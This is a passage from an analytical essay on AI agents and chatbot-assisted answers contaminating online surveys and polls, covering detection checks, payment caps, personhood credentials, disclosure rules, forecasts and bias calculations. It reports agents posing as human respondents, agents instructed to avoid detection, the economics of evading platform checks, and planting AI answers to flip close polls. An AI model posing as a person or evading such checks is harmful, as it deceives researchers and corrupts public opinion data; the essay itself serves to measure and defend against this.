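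Suppose a test catches 90% of AI-written answers and wrongly flags 0.6% of human ones, the false-positive rate Prolific gives for its own check. Over 100 studies with written answers, an honest worker would average 0.6 flags. Someone who used a chatbot in one of every 18 studies, about the rate among the heaviest users in Sehgal and colleagues' data, would average between five and six. If the platform investigated anyone with four or more flags, it would catch about 80% of these chatbot users and 0.3% of honest workers.

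The calculation assumes that false flags fall at random, but someone who dictates answers, or writes them in another program and pastes them in, may trigger the test every time. The repeated flags would make the platform very confident in a wrong judgment, so it needs to ask such people for an explanation before it bans them.

Review also depends on researchers reporting suspected AI use. Xu and Malkin write that Prolific handles these reports through its support portal and has complex rules about rejecting work. They think this probably leads to under-reporting, although the rules protect workers.

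Payment rules make cheating less profitable. The strategy in Verasight's *A Simple, but Crucial, Strategy* (2026) is to limit how many surveys each person receives. CloudResearch calculates that an agent costing $0.05 a survey keeps about 97% of a $1.50 reward. At 200 surveys a day, an account would earn about $290 a day, but at two surveys a week it would earn less than $3 a week. The cap also limits what honest members can earn, and a company that uses it needs a larger panel to collect the same number of answers.

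Platforms can also refuse to pay. Gordon argues that cheating isn't worthwhile, partly because workers can lose earnings and be permanently excluded, and he calls chatbot help "fairly straightforward to police". Yet researchers paid for all 60 submissions in which Sehgal and colleagues found that a worker had used ChatGPT despite a ban. By the rule of three, the true refusal rate in such cases is probably below 5%.

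Some researchers pay on principle. Xu and Malkin paid everyone, whatever they suspected. That avoids penalising honest people whom a check has wrongly flagged.

The claim that first-party platforms are well protected is therefore strongest for agents with no real member behind them. Prolific's own count and an independent one by Zhang and colleagues both found few agents there. The claim is much weaker for members who use chatbots, because they have already passed the identity checks and rarely lose money.

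### Proving that someone is a person

An ID check tells a company more than it needs to know. Adler and colleagues propose a "personhood credential", which shows that its holder is a real and distinct person without showing who. The system would work like this:

1. Maria proves to an issuer, for example a tax office, that she is a person who has not had a credential before. The issuer puts one on her phone.
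2. When she joins a survey panel, her phone produces a code that is always the same for that panel. It also sends a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows the code came from a valid credential without revealing which one.
3. If she tries to open another account there, her phone produces the same code and the panel refuses. The panel can also ban her without knowing her name.
4. A different panel receives a different code. The two companies can't match the codes, even with the issuer's help.

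The security depends on two things that Adler and colleagues say AI can't do: pass as a person offline and break modern cryptography.

World is the best-known working scheme. Its device, the Orb, scans people's irises to check that they have not enrolled before. About 17.9 million people had signed up by April 2026, roughly 1.1 million of them in North America, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). Tinder, Zoom and Docusign have announced support for it, according to Fortune (2026). World's app became available in more than 150 countries in October, but users must still visit an Orb to prove they are human, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*.

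*Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) compares World with the alternatives. Privacy Pass, which Cloudflare and Apple have deployed, gives browsers anonymous tokens, but these show only that someone solved a puzzle or has a genuine device. Other proposals rely on an account, a subscription or a phone number, which an attacker can get as cheaply as anyone else.

The European Union has a stronger starting point because each member state must offer residents a free digital wallet holding an official identity record. However, under rules that apply from 24 December 2026, a website must register before it can request any information from a wallet, which a university team running one survey is unlikely to want to do. Porcelli suggests that a single registered organisation could check each person's wallet and give their browser a limited number of anonymous tokens, which any site could accept without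 registering. Nobody has deployed this, and it can't limit how many identities a person has until wallets gain a feature they lack.

The privacy objection is strongest against World. Regulators in Bavaria, Brazil, Kenya, South Korea and Spain have investigated it, and some have fined it or told it to delete data, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP (2025). Biometric Update reports that Chile has acted against it for collecting minors' biometrics. *BioBind* (2026) describes a draft World design for re-checking users that would match faces from raw images in a sealed area of a cloud server. World also has a separate method that matches faces on the user's phone.

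Adler and colleagues reply that a credential needs no biometrics and that its codes can't be traced. That addresses tracking, but an issuer still has to check each person at the start and can refuse them. They suggest several issuers so that no single one controls access. Each issuer would limit people to one credential, so a panel that accepted five issuers could let one person open five accounts.

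Personhood checks would also exclude some people, including anyone who lives far from an Orb. *ShadowPath* (2026) warns that people with weak devices, poor connections or accessibility needs may face delays or be shut out, and it recommends offering other ways to get in. *Reconceptualizing Age Assurance as a Sociotechnical Problem* (2026) argues that people wrongly refused by online age checks need an explanation and a way to appeal, which cryptography can't provide. An appeal may also need evidence that privacy rules require the company to delete promptly, and the same problem would arise with personhood checks.

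For surveys, a credential might exclude fewer people than voter-file matching, because it would not ask for the name and address that half of Pew's respondents withheld. But it would not show who answered the questions. Holders rented out their credentials in an earlier scheme, Idena, and Porcelli's design deliberately lets people send programs in their place, within their own quota. A panel using this design could limit each person to one account, but an agent might still give the answers.

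### Agents that identify themselves

Surveys could turn away agents that identify themselves. Porcelli describes Web Bot Auth, which lets an automated program sign its requests cryptographically so that a website can confirm which program sent them. Nobody could impersonate a well-known agent without its key. But an operator who wants to deceive the survey can leave out the signature, so an unsigned request is no evidence that a person sent it.

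Others are trying to link an agent to the person it acts for. Axios reports that the software companies Okta and Vercel are working with World on ways to confirm that a real person approved an AI system's actions. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) reports that World launched tools in October that combine such checks with fraud protection for banks. Confirming approval is useful when an agent makes a payment, but it doesn't help a pollster, who wants the person's own opinion.

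Commercial agents sometimes decline surveys even without these defenses. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin ran agents from Google, Anthropic and Perplexity 90 times each on versions of their drone survey. Google's Gemini agent never completed one, because the consent form called for human answers. When the survey asked people not to use AI, Anthropic's Claude agent declined all 30 times and Perplexity's finished 7 of 30 times. Without that request, both completed the survey at least half the time under ordinary instructions. They were less likely to finish when told to avoid detection.

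The survey also asked which AI tools the respondent had used, and the agents named one or more in 61 of the 63 surveys they completed. Researchers should include both the request and the question, because they cost almost nothing and exclude no human respondents. They work only against agents whose operators have not tried to get around them. Westwood's agent, built on a commercial model, answered survey questions in character, so an agent's reluctance to pose as a person depends on how someone sets it up. The products may also have changed since February.

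### What pollsters have to disclose

In May 2026 the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the professional body for pollsters, published a task force report, *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026). The report distinguishes four ways respondents use AI: light editing, having a chatbot write an answer, sending an agent, and using a "digital clone" trained on their own writing. It suggests handling the first two with clear instructions and disclosure, and deceptive agents with detection and controls on the survey process. David Rothschild and three other task force members had signed the reply to Westwood.

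In June, AAPOR members amended the association's code of ethics. *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) now defines respondents as human beings and says that nobody should call AI-generated data a poll or survey. Pollsters must publish the number of human responses from each source they used, which should reveal when a vendor has gone outside its own panel. They must also describe any screening for bots or fake profiles and any follow-up contact to confirm identities. If they took no steps to check data quality, they have to say so.

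The code does not specify which barriers pollsters should use. Its rule on data quality calls for a description of their checks but not for the checks' error rates. A pollster can therefore report the number of respondents who passed as the number of human responses, and without the error rates, readers can't work out how many of those respondents might be agents.

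## What can be forecast, and how have past forecasts done?

The barriers that keep most AI agents out of paid surveys in 2026 may fail by 2028, so anyone planning a poll or a long study needs a rough forecast. Published forecasts have been little help so far because most come from companies that sell AI products or bot protection, and few forecasters have said exactly what they were counting.

### Cloudflare's missed date

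At the Web Summit conference in November 2025, someone asked Cloudflare CEO Matthew Prince when bot traffic would exceed human traffic. After checking its data, Cloudflare forecast the second half of 2027 (Rijo, 2026, *Cloudflare CEO expects bot traffic to hit 1,000 times human*). When asked again in March 2026, the company moved its forecast to the first half of 2027. In May, Prince's staff told him that bot traffic had already passed human traffic, and he announced this on 3 June.

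On that account, the crossing came at least 13 months before the period Prince forecast in November and at least seven months before the one he forecast in March. But accounts of the March forecast differ. OECD's *Cloudflare CEO Predicts AI Bots Will Surpass Human Web Traffic by 2027*, an entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, gives the date as "by 2027", while Osmonbekov's article gives it as the end of 2027.

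The choice of unit matters much more than these few months.

| What is counted | When bots passed people | A forecast of 2027 was |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic to sites that Thales protects | 2023 or 2024 | at least two years late |
| HTML requests on Cloudflare's network | by the start of 2025 | at least two years late |
| All requests on Cloudflare's network | not by September 2026 | too early, if growth stays the same |

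Thales has two dates because Osmonbekov reports that bots overtook people on its measure in 2023, while Scroll.media's *Will There Be More Bots Than People?* gives 2024 and calls it the first time in a decade. If Scroll.media is right, bots had also outnumbered people about ten years earlier, and Prince's "first time in the Internet's history" was wrong on that measure too.

The last row shows that Cloudflare saw 43 bot requests for every 100 human ones in the third quarter of 2025 and 55 a year later. If that ratio keeps growing by 28% a year, bot requests will outnumber human ones around the start of 2029.

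Prince's announcement in June used HTML requests. If his November 2025 prediction used the same unit, the event he predicted had already happened. The figures were available then, since Cloudflare published them in its annual review a few weeks later. His staff may have noticed the crossing in May because Cloudflare added a file-type filter to its public bot chart that month. Prince wrote that the date was unclear because the data were "a bit messy", according to Tom's Hardware.

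Rynne Whitnah of IBM said on a company podcast that scrapers and search crawlers had long outnumbered people. She added that AMP, a Google feature that serves readers stored copies of web pages, probably lowers the human count.

### A thousand bots for every person

In August 2026 Cloudflare's finance chief, Thomas Seifert, told investors that bot traffic could be 1,000 times human traffic in five years "if the current trends continue". People would then be a "rounding error", according to TechSpot's *Cloudflare says humans could become a "rounding error"* (2026). Prince repeated the forecast in September. Both men admitted that their past predictions on the subject had all been wrong. Seifert said he had "called it wrong at every point", according to TechRadar's *Cloudflare chief says humans will soon be 'a rounding error'*.

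The reports don't include a calculation of the growth the forecast requires. In June 2026 there were about 1.35 bot requests for HTML for every human one. To reach 1,000 in five years, that ratio would have to grow 3.7-fold every year. The ratio for all requests, not just HTML, grew 1.28-fold in the past year. At that pace, the HTML ratio would reach about 4.6 by 2031.

One small part of the traffic, AI agents, has grown much faster. Agents made very roughly 0.07% of HTML requests in late 2025, and HUMAN Security recorded 27% growth in its agent traffic in August 2026. If agent traffic kept growing that much every month, agents alone would be making 1,000 times as many requests as people in less than five years. At 13% a month, it would take nine years.

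Seifert's forecast is therefore plausible only if agent traffic, now tiny, keeps growing at close to its early rate until it is about 600,000 times larger. The monthly growth rate that HUMAN measures has already slowed from an average of 44% in 2025. Each extra request also costs somebody money, and Seifert told investors that such growth would require his company to become much more efficient.

Even from a correct forecast of agents' share of requests, we would learn little about how much people still do themselves. If an agent makes 1,000 times as many requests per task as a person, people would still be doing half of all tasks when agents make 99.9% of requests.

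### Where "90% of online content" came from

*Facing reality?* (2022), a report on deepfakes by Europol, the European Union's police agency, cited experts' estimate that as much as 90% of online content might be synthetic by 2026. Europol defined synthetic media as media generated or manipulated by AI.

With a few weeks of 2026 left, the measurements are far lower. Bestvater and colleagues at Pew flagged 10% of English-language web pages from July 2026, and 35% of the dated pages published since ChatGPT's release. Visokay and colleagues estimated that about 24% of pages in August contained AI-written or AI-edited text. These measurements cover only text. The share for pictures depends heavily on the definition, because many phones use machine learning to process every photograph, and a loose definition of "manipulated" would include all of those pictures.

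Europol's footnote for the estimate cites only *Deepfakes*, a 2020 book by the writer Nina Schick, although Europol consulted more than 80 law-enforcement experts for the report. Schick has given the estimate elsewhere for narrower categories of content. *We need to talk about data*, her undated article for an accountants' institute, gives it as 90% of all online video within five to seven years. In an interview published as episode #96 of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), she gave it as up to 90% of audiovisual content by the end of the decade. She attributed it to "some experts" she had been talking to and called it "a really punchy stat".

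Europol may have arrived at 2026 because five to seven years from 2020 is 2025 to 2027. Nina Schick's profile at the speakers' agency Riva Media, *Nina Schick author, advisor and speaker, specialising in Generative AI*, gives her book's prediction as over 90% of online content by 2030.

Others then changed Europol's claim further. The World of Weird Things blog post *Yes, the dead internet theory is coming true* turned it into 90% of everything we *see* online, which is a claim about views. A September 2026 post from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) gives Europol's figure as 92%.

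Europol's version of the forecast was wrong for text. The deadline for the version about audiovisual content is the end of the decade. The deadline for the version about video falls between 2025 and 2027 if Schick was counting from 2020, but there seems to be no published measurement of the AI share of online video to compare it with.

Victor Riparbelli, who runs the AI video company Synthesia, made a similar forecast around 2020, predicting that AI would generate 95% of internet content by 2025. Riparbelli (2025) wrote in *The chaotic future of AI video is coming soon* that it was "hard to measure where we are exactly" but that the web would get close in the coming years. Schick's profile lists Synthesia among the companies she advises, but there is no evidence that Riparbelli was one of her experts.

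Timothy Shoup of the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies gave a higher forecast of 99% to 99.9% by 2025 to 2030, conditional on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, "getting loose". The headline of Tech Newsday's *AI content to dominate online landscape by 2030* (2023) omitted this condition. Nobody can say whether the condition was met, so the forecast can't be scored.

### Drawing a curve through Pew's figures

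A trend forecast assumes a shape for the curve through past measurements and extends it. The shape matters because a share can't go above 100%. The same World of Weird Things post predicted that bots would make up 99.96% of traffic by 2037, because bot traffic was growing by about 5% a year. Raising a share of about half by 5% every year gives that figure, and would give 105% a year later. If the *amount* of bot traffic instead grew by 5% a year from half of the total, and human traffic stayed level, bots would make up about 65% of traffic after 13 years.

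Forecasters usually avoid this with a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. It assumes that the odds, the AI share divided by the human share, multiply by the same number in each period. Pew's detector flagged these shares of .com pages in four successive half-years, the last beginning in January 2026:

4.70%, 5.48%, 6.64%, 9.35%

The odds rose from 0.0493 (4.70 ÷ 95.30) in the first half-year to 0.1031 in the last, three half-years later, which is a factor of 1.279 per half-year. Four more half-years of growth at that rate, to the first half of 2028, would multiply the odds by 2.67 to 0.276, or a share of 22%.

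The last two points alone give a factor of 1.45 per step and a share of 31%. The table also includes a curve through the first and last points that levels off at 40% instead of 100%.

| Curve | First half of 2028 | First half of 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| First and last points | 22% | 55% |
| Last two points | 31% | 81% |
| First and last points, levelling off at 40% | 19% | 33% |

All three curves pass through the latest measurement, but they differ by 12 percentage points two years ahead and by 48 five years ahead. The data can't show which ceiling is right, because the share is still too low for the curve to have started flattening. There is some evidence that ceilings exist. Graphite, a search-marketing firm, tracked the AI share of new online articles and found that it levelled off, at about 50% when the firm repeated the work with three detectors, according to UTS. Graphite measured new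 articles rather than all pages, but the AI share of all pages could level off too.

Small errors in the last figure also grow in the forecast. If that figure were 8.35% rather than 9.35%, the curve through the last two points would give 20% for 2028 instead of 31%. Pew's sampling error is only about 0.3 points either way, because the figure is based on 41,116 pages. But a change in which sites Common Crawl visits, or in how well the detector recognises the newest models, could easily shift the figure by a point.

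The method would also have done badly a year ago. A logistic curve drawn through the first two figures would have predicted 7.4% for the first half of 2026, two percentage points below what Pew found.

Over much of the same period, the share of Prolific submissions made with ChatGPT's help stayed at about 1% among the weekly users Sehgal and colleagues studied. A forecast based on that trend is 1% in 2028. Both series cover the same generation of chatbots, so better and cheaper models can't be enough on their own to make a share rise.

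Different incentives probably explain the difference. A website owner who uses AI to publish ten times as many pages may get more visitors, and every extra page raises the AI share. A Prolific worker can only fill the places that researchers offer, and risks losing their account by using AI. The comparison is imperfect because the Prolific series can't show growth from new ChatGPT users and doesn't measure agents.

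### What would make agents more common

Forecasting from causes means identifying what stops agents now and what could change that. Capability is no longer the main obstacle, since commercial agents can complete ordinary questionnaires. Better models will therefore matter mostly by making detection easier to avoid.

The only agent that passed every test in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* cost $6.23 to run per survey, and each survey paid $1. If running costs halve every year, a similar agent will break even in about two and a half years, in 2029. If they fall by five-sixths a year, it will break even in about one year. Westwood estimates that an agent that doesn't imitate human typing can cost as little as $0.05 per survey. Such an agent is already profitable on surveys that don't try to detect it.

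The operator also has to pay for accounts. Write *w* for the pay per survey, *c* for the running cost, *N* for the number of paid surveys before the platform closes the account and *A* for the price of the account. The profit from each account is

*N*(*w* − *c*) − *A*.

Suppose a verified account costs $50, which is a guess, and each survey pays $1 and costs $0.05 to run. The operator needs 53 paid surveys to recover the $50. If a check catches 10% of the agent's surveys and the platform closes the account at the first catch, the account averages nine paid surveys and the operator loses about $41. If the check catches only 1%, the account averages 99 paid surveys and the operator earns about $44. The operator breaks even when the check catches about 2%.

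Even a weak check removes the profit when accounts are expensive, but when a new account costs nothing, the operator makes money unless the check catches about 95% of surveys. The same agent could therefore be rare on Prolific and common in a marketplace. Real platforms respond more slowly than in the example, because closing accounts after one flag would also remove honest members. The calculation also doesn't apply to someone willing to lose money to influence a poll.

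Consumer agents could raise the share of AI respondents even if no fraud business is involved. A genuine panel member already has an account and may already pay for an agent, so having it answer a survey costs almost nothing extra. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month, according to Fortune. Dots can browse the web and use any accounts their owner connects. CNA reported in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Muse, Meta's agent, in a month and a half.

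The number of people who have an agent is a poor guide to how many use one for surveys. The best evidence on how people use agents comes from *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025), which analysed hundreds of millions of queries to Perplexity's Comet browser from July to October 2025. The researchers, all but one of whom work for Perplexity, sorted what people asked the agent to do into 90 tasks, and taking surveys isn't one of them. The most common task, at 9% of agent queries, was help with course exercises, which is also the closest on the list to answering a questionnaire.

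They also found that people who got Comet on its first day made nine times as many agent queries as those who got it at general release in October. The first group had access to the browser for about five times as long, which probably explains much of the gap. Still, later adopters may be lighter users, so agent use could grow more slowly than the number of users.

### Illustrative ranges for early 2028

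These causes fit into a short formula for the share of survey answers that come from agents:

share = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *u* × *d* × (1 − *m*)

*a* is the share of answers, after the platform's checks, from accounts that exist only to run agents. Among genuine members' answers, *u* is the share from members who have a suitable agent, *d* is the share of their surveys that they hand over to the agent, and *m* is the share of those surveys that the platform catches and removes.

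The table applies the formula to the first half of 2028, the same period as the Pew projection. The figures are the author's illustrations, and no published study directly supports the inputs. The two rows for each setting show a calm case and a bad case, and the range between them is not a margin of error.

| Setting | *a* | *u* | *d* | *m* | Agents' share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability panel, calm | 0% | 20% | 1% | 0% | 0.2% |
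| Probability panel, bad | 0% | 40% | 5% | 0% | 2% |
| First-party platform, calm | 0.5% | 20% | 1% | 50% | 0.6% |
| First-party platform, bad | 2% | 60% | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Marketplace, calm | 2% | 20% | 1% | 0% | 2% |
| Marketplace, bad | 20% | 60% | 10% | 0% | 25% |

The optimistic scenarios assume that agents able to evade detection still cost more to run than surveys pay, and that few agent owners think of using them for surveys. The pessimistic scenarios assume that the cost of running these agents has fallen below what surveys pay.

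In the bad case for first-party platforms, about as many members have agents as now use ChatGPT weekly on Prolific, proportionally. These members give their agents one survey in ten, nearly twice the rate at which the heaviest ChatGPT users in Sehgal and colleagues' study got help. The 2% for *a* is the top of the plausible range for agents on Prolific today, while the 20% for marketplaces is double the top of the range there. Probability panels get lower values for *u* and *d* because their members take few surveys and nobody can join to make money.

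In the bad case for a first-party platform, three of the five points come from genuine members who hand surveys to AI agents, so stricter identity checks would do little to reduce them. In the bad case for a marketplace, 20 of the 25 points come from accounts that only run agents, and stricter checks could remove most of them.

The least certain number is *d*, the share of surveys that owners hand over to their agents. Nobody has measured it for any consumer agent. If it were 30% instead of 10%, the bad case for first-party platforms would rise from 5% to 11%. A platform could estimate *d* by comparing the same members' browser records before and after a popular agent's release.

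The formula doesn't work for open survey links, because the share of automated answers depends mostly on whether someone with a program finds the link. A more useful forecast would be the chance that automated answers flood a link that pays $10 and stays open for six months. Someone could estimate this from a list of such surveys, but the list would have to include surveys that had no trouble, because published accounts mostly come from researchers who were attacked.

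For social platforms, the natural unit is the post. The earlier formula for the automated share of posts applies, except that *p* now includes only accounts run by language models.

- **Calm case:** 0.5% of accounts, posting twice as often as people, make 1% of posts.
- **Bad case:** 5% of accounts, posting five times as often, make about 21% of posts.

The 5% in the bad case equals Meta's estimate for *all* fake accounts on Facebook in late 2025, so that case assumes that nearly all of them become AI-run or that new AI accounts add to them. The range is very wide because no one has published an estimate of *p* for any large platform.

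The social forecast also needs a clear definition of an AI-run account, including whether a person's account counts if their own agent writes birthday greetings from it. A forecaster should decide this before 2028, because Meta now runs both the largest social networks and one of the main consumer agents.

### What a checkable forecast needs

Forecasting sites usually require users who post a question to state how it will be settled. Metaculus, where people give probabilities for future events, has questions on when someone will announce a "weakly general" AI and on jobs in knowledge-intensive work. It seems to have none on the share of accounts, answers or requests that come from AI.

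Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, hosted a question titled *Bot-generated content makes up over 30% of social media engagement*. It covered any major platform, had a deadline of 1 September 2025, and would resolve "yes" on credible evidence from research, company reports or reputable journalists. Engagement could mean likes, shares, comments or views.

That question had a date and a loosely defined unit, but no measuring method. It accepted any reputable study of any of several platforms and kinds of engagement, so the answer could depend on who published the highest number. One study using a bot detector with a high false-positive rate would be enough for a "yes". If nobody published a study, the question would resolve "no" even if the share were 40%.

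A better forecast would look like this:

There is an 80% chance that the detector Open Pangram, with a threshold of 0.2, will flag between 13% and 33% of .com pages in a random sample of English-language pages from Common Crawl's snapshots for January to June 2028.

The range is again the author's judgement, and is a little wider than the 2028 projections from the Pew series. The forecast uses pages as its unit and has a fixed date. Pew's next count could settle it. If Pew doesn't repeat the study, someone else can, because the detector and the archive are both public.

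The probability also matters because it lets us compare forecasters. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. One result proves little, but the average over many questions shows whose probabilities deserve trust. Neither Prince nor Europol's source gave a probability, so their forecasts can't be scored this way.

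The forecast also has to allow for drift, meaning changes in the detector's accuracy. Suppose 25% of pages in 2028 contain AI text and the detector wrongly flags 1% of human pages. If it catches 90% of AI pages, it will flag 23% of all pages. If it catches only 72.5% because newer models write in ways it wasn't trained on, it will flag 19%. The reported share would be four points lower even though the true share was still 25%.

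Updating the detector would solve this but break the comparison with earlier years. Researchers can preserve the comparison by running the old and new versions on the same archived pages. They should also test both on human pages from before ChatGPT and on new text from the latest models, then publish the corrected share beside the raw one.

Detectors may also stop working. Manifold users put the chance that useful AI detection for photos and videos will exist in December 2028 at 31% (*Will photo/video "AI detection" meaningfully exist in December 2028?*). The question sets a low bar, requiring a tool to catch more than half of fully AI-generated images and placing no limit on how many real ones it may flag.

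The AI share of survey respondents is harder to forecast than the AI share of web pages because nobody can collect mouse movements from past respondents. Publishing a fixed set of tests also helps cheaters pass them, as an expert who knew Zhang and colleagues' tests in advance showed.

A forecast about survey agents should therefore specify a fixed procedure for measuring them, even though the test questions will change. For example, researchers could write new tests each year, keep them secret until the data are collected, and try them on people in person and on that year's agents. They would then use the rates at which people fail and agents pass to correct the failure rate on each platform. A forecast could predict the corrected share of agents on a named platform and give a date for publishing the tests so that others could check the result.

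## How few AI answers does it take to mislead a survey?

AI answers distort a survey result only to the extent that they differ from the answers people would have given. Write *s* for AI's share of the answers to a question. The error is then

bias = *s* × (average AI answer − average human answer).

Suppose 50% of people and 80% of agents would say yes to a question. If agents give 5% of the answers, the bias is 0.05 × 30, or 1.5 percentage points, and the survey reports 51.5%.

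A survey of 1,000 people has a sampling error of about 3 points either way, so nobody would notice this bias. If agents also make up 5% of a survey of 10,000, the bias is the same, but the sampling error is only about 1 point, so the true figure of 50% falls outside the survey's range. On average, the contaminated survey of 10,000 is about as accurate as a clean survey of 1,000.

The formula also implies that a 1% share of AI answers can't move a percentage by more than 1 point, because two percentages can't differ by more than 100 points. Roughly 1% of Prolific submissions had help from ChatGPT. But *s* is the share of AI answers within whichever group the survey reports on. If 200 respondents in a poll of 1,600 say they are under 30, and 20 of those are agents, then agents make up 1.25% of the poll but 10% of its under-30 group.

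The size of the error also depends on the question. The table shows what a survey would report if 5% of its answers came from each of three sources.

| Source of 5% of the answers | Question to which 50% of people say yes | Behaviour that 1% of people report |
|---|---|---|
| Random clicking between yes and no | 50% | 3.5% |
| Always saying yes | 52.5% | 6.0% |
| Always saying no | 47.5% | 0.95% |

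Random clicking has no effect on the result of an evenly split question but more than triples the measured rate of the rare behaviour. Agents may distort estimates of rare behaviours less than careless people do. Westwood's agent never claimed to have visited the moon or been elected president, so a few such agents would hardly have changed the figures for drinking bleach.

### Why some effects shrink and others grow

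In a survey experiment, researchers give randomly chosen groups different versions of a text and compare their answers. The same formula applies, with the average answers replaced by the effects of the text on AI and on people:

bias = *s* × (effect on AI − effect on people).

An agent that ignores the text shows no effect, so the measured effect shrinks in proportion to *s*. Asher and colleagues, who built the keystroke tool described earlier, simulated 10% AI assistance. According to Sehgal and colleagues, the effect fell from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations (a measure of how much answers vary), a 10% drop, which matches the formula. To have an 80% chance of detecting the smaller effect, a researcher needs about 121 people per group instead of 98.

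In Westwood and Frederick's simulation, by contrast, 4.4% assistance inflated a result by 2.3 percentage points. For that to happen, the AI-assisted answers would have to differ from the human ones by about 52 points (2.3 / 0.044), a very large gap. Rothschild and colleagues noted that the questionnaire is missing, so readers can't check whether such a gap is realistic. At the 1% rate of assistance that Sehgal and colleagues found, the same simulation would inflate the result by about half a point.

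AI answers inflate an experiment's measured effect when the AI reacts to the text more strongly than people do. Westwood gave his agent a well-known experiment on whether Americans would support a military strike on another country. Only some versions describe the country as a democracy. In over 84% of trials, the agent correctly guessed that the researchers expected less support for attacking a democracy.

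| Who answered | Support, not a democracy | Support, democracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, in a 2019 replication | 50% | 41% | 9 points |
| Westwood's agent | 57% | 23% | 34 points |

If 5% of respondents were agents like this, the measured difference would be about 10 points instead of 9. In a second experiment, on attitudes to welfare, the agents exaggerated much less, by about 3 points.

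Westwood worries that agents could create effects where none exist. Under the formula, if people ignored the text entirely and agents reacted by 34 points, a 5% share of agents would produce a false effect of 1.7 points. An experiment would need over 6,000 respondents per group for an effect that small to be statistically significant. At the low shares measured so far, agents are therefore more likely to exaggerate real effects slightly than to invent new ones, unless a study attracts many more agents than usual.

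### How AI answers differ from human ones

Most of what researchers know about how AI answers differ from human ones comes from companies and academics who openly use models in place of respondents. They usually describe a person to the model and ask it to answer as that person. Someone running agents for money might well do the same, as Westwood did, so these tests are a reasonable guide to how covert agents would answer.

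Pew Research Center tested "digital twins", models that receive a detailed profile of a real person and answer for them. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reported in September that the twins estimated public opinion poorly and made the most errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. The twins also exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look nearly universal, according to the report's chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*.

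AI answers that exaggerate group differences can distort a survey's comparisons between groups even when its overall result is right. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) gives an example in which a model's answers are slightly too high for one group and too low, by the same amount, for another. The errors cancel in the overall average but add up in the comparison between the groups. If the model is 10 points too high for Democrats and 10 points too low for Republicans, a fully synthetic survey overstates the gap between the parties by 20 points. If agents give 5% of the answers in each party, the survey overstates the gap by 1 point.

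*Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, overstated partisan and racial hostility about sevenfold, the largest published distortion of this kind. If 5% of a survey's answers came from such a model, the survey would overstate that hostility by about 30%. Newer models may be more accurate, but Pew's results show that the tendency to exaggerate has not disappeared.

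In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns found that digital twins made the opposite error, pulling party groups towards an even split. Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, compared three models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada and found that the models compressed group differences on some topics and exaggerated them on others. Their answers for particular groups were less accurate than the survey's average applied to every group. The models were also less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work.

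Even the direction of the error can be hard to predict, and it depends on details that only the person running the agents knows. When Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) changed the order of the facts about respondents that they gave a model, some overall results changed by more than ten points. A researcher who knew exactly how many agents had taken a survey still couldn't correct for the bias without knowing the agents' instructions.

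AI answers tend to be more positive than human ones, according to work cited in *Too Open for Opinion?* (2025), and Stanford Graduate School of Business describes them as "suspiciously nice". Westwood's agent never agreed with two of the statements on a scale that measures a wish for chaos, probably because its model's safety training discourages such answers. A survey of loneliness, prejudice or anger would therefore probably understate these problems if agents took part.

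Synthetic respondents also use a narrower range of answers than people do, and their answers to related questions agree too closely, according to *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026). Researchers often report an effect relative to how much answers vary, so a narrower range makes the same difference look bigger. A team that uses such data to plan a study will expect too large an effect and recruit too few people.

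The gap is smallest on questions that pollsters ask often. Morris and colleagues report that digital twins came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Increasing the number of twins from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 points to 6.7, as the formula predicts for error caused by bias. In Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, synthetic polls of 14 races had a typical error of 8.3 points on the winning margin, against 6.4 for polling averages. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it benefits from this result. But even with no human respondents, the synthetic polls did only about 2 points worse, so a few uninstructed agents would probably do little harm to a poll of a well-known race.

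### Flipping the leader in a close race

Someone who wants to change a poll's result can choose the AI answers so that they differ as much as possible from the human ones. Westwood examined seven leading national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, with an average of 1,599 respondents each. He calculated that adding between 10 and 52 AI answers, depending on the poll, would have put the other candidate ahead.

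A few planted answers would be enough because the race was close. In a poll of 1,599 people, a 1-point lead is 16 people. Each planted answer for the trailing candidate cuts the lead by one person, so 17 would reverse it. Westwood's 10 to 52 answers would reverse leads of roughly 0.6 to 3 points. Reversing a 10-point lead would take about 160 answers, or 9% of the enlarged poll.

A lead this small is weak evidence of who is ahead. If one candidate truly led by 1 point, about a third of polls of this size would show the other ahead by chance, even with no AI answers. Dartmouth's press release, *How AI can rig polls* (2025), says the planted answers would have "flipped the predicted outcome", but a careful pollster would have called most of these races too close to predict.

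Westwood also calculated that 55 to 97 planted answers would push the new leader's advantage beyond the margin of error. He seems to have used the margin for one candidate's share, about 2.5 points. The margin for a lead is nearly twice as large, because a vote that moves from one candidate to the other changes the lead by two. With the larger margin, the attack would take roughly 90 to 135 answers, or 5% to 8% of the poll.

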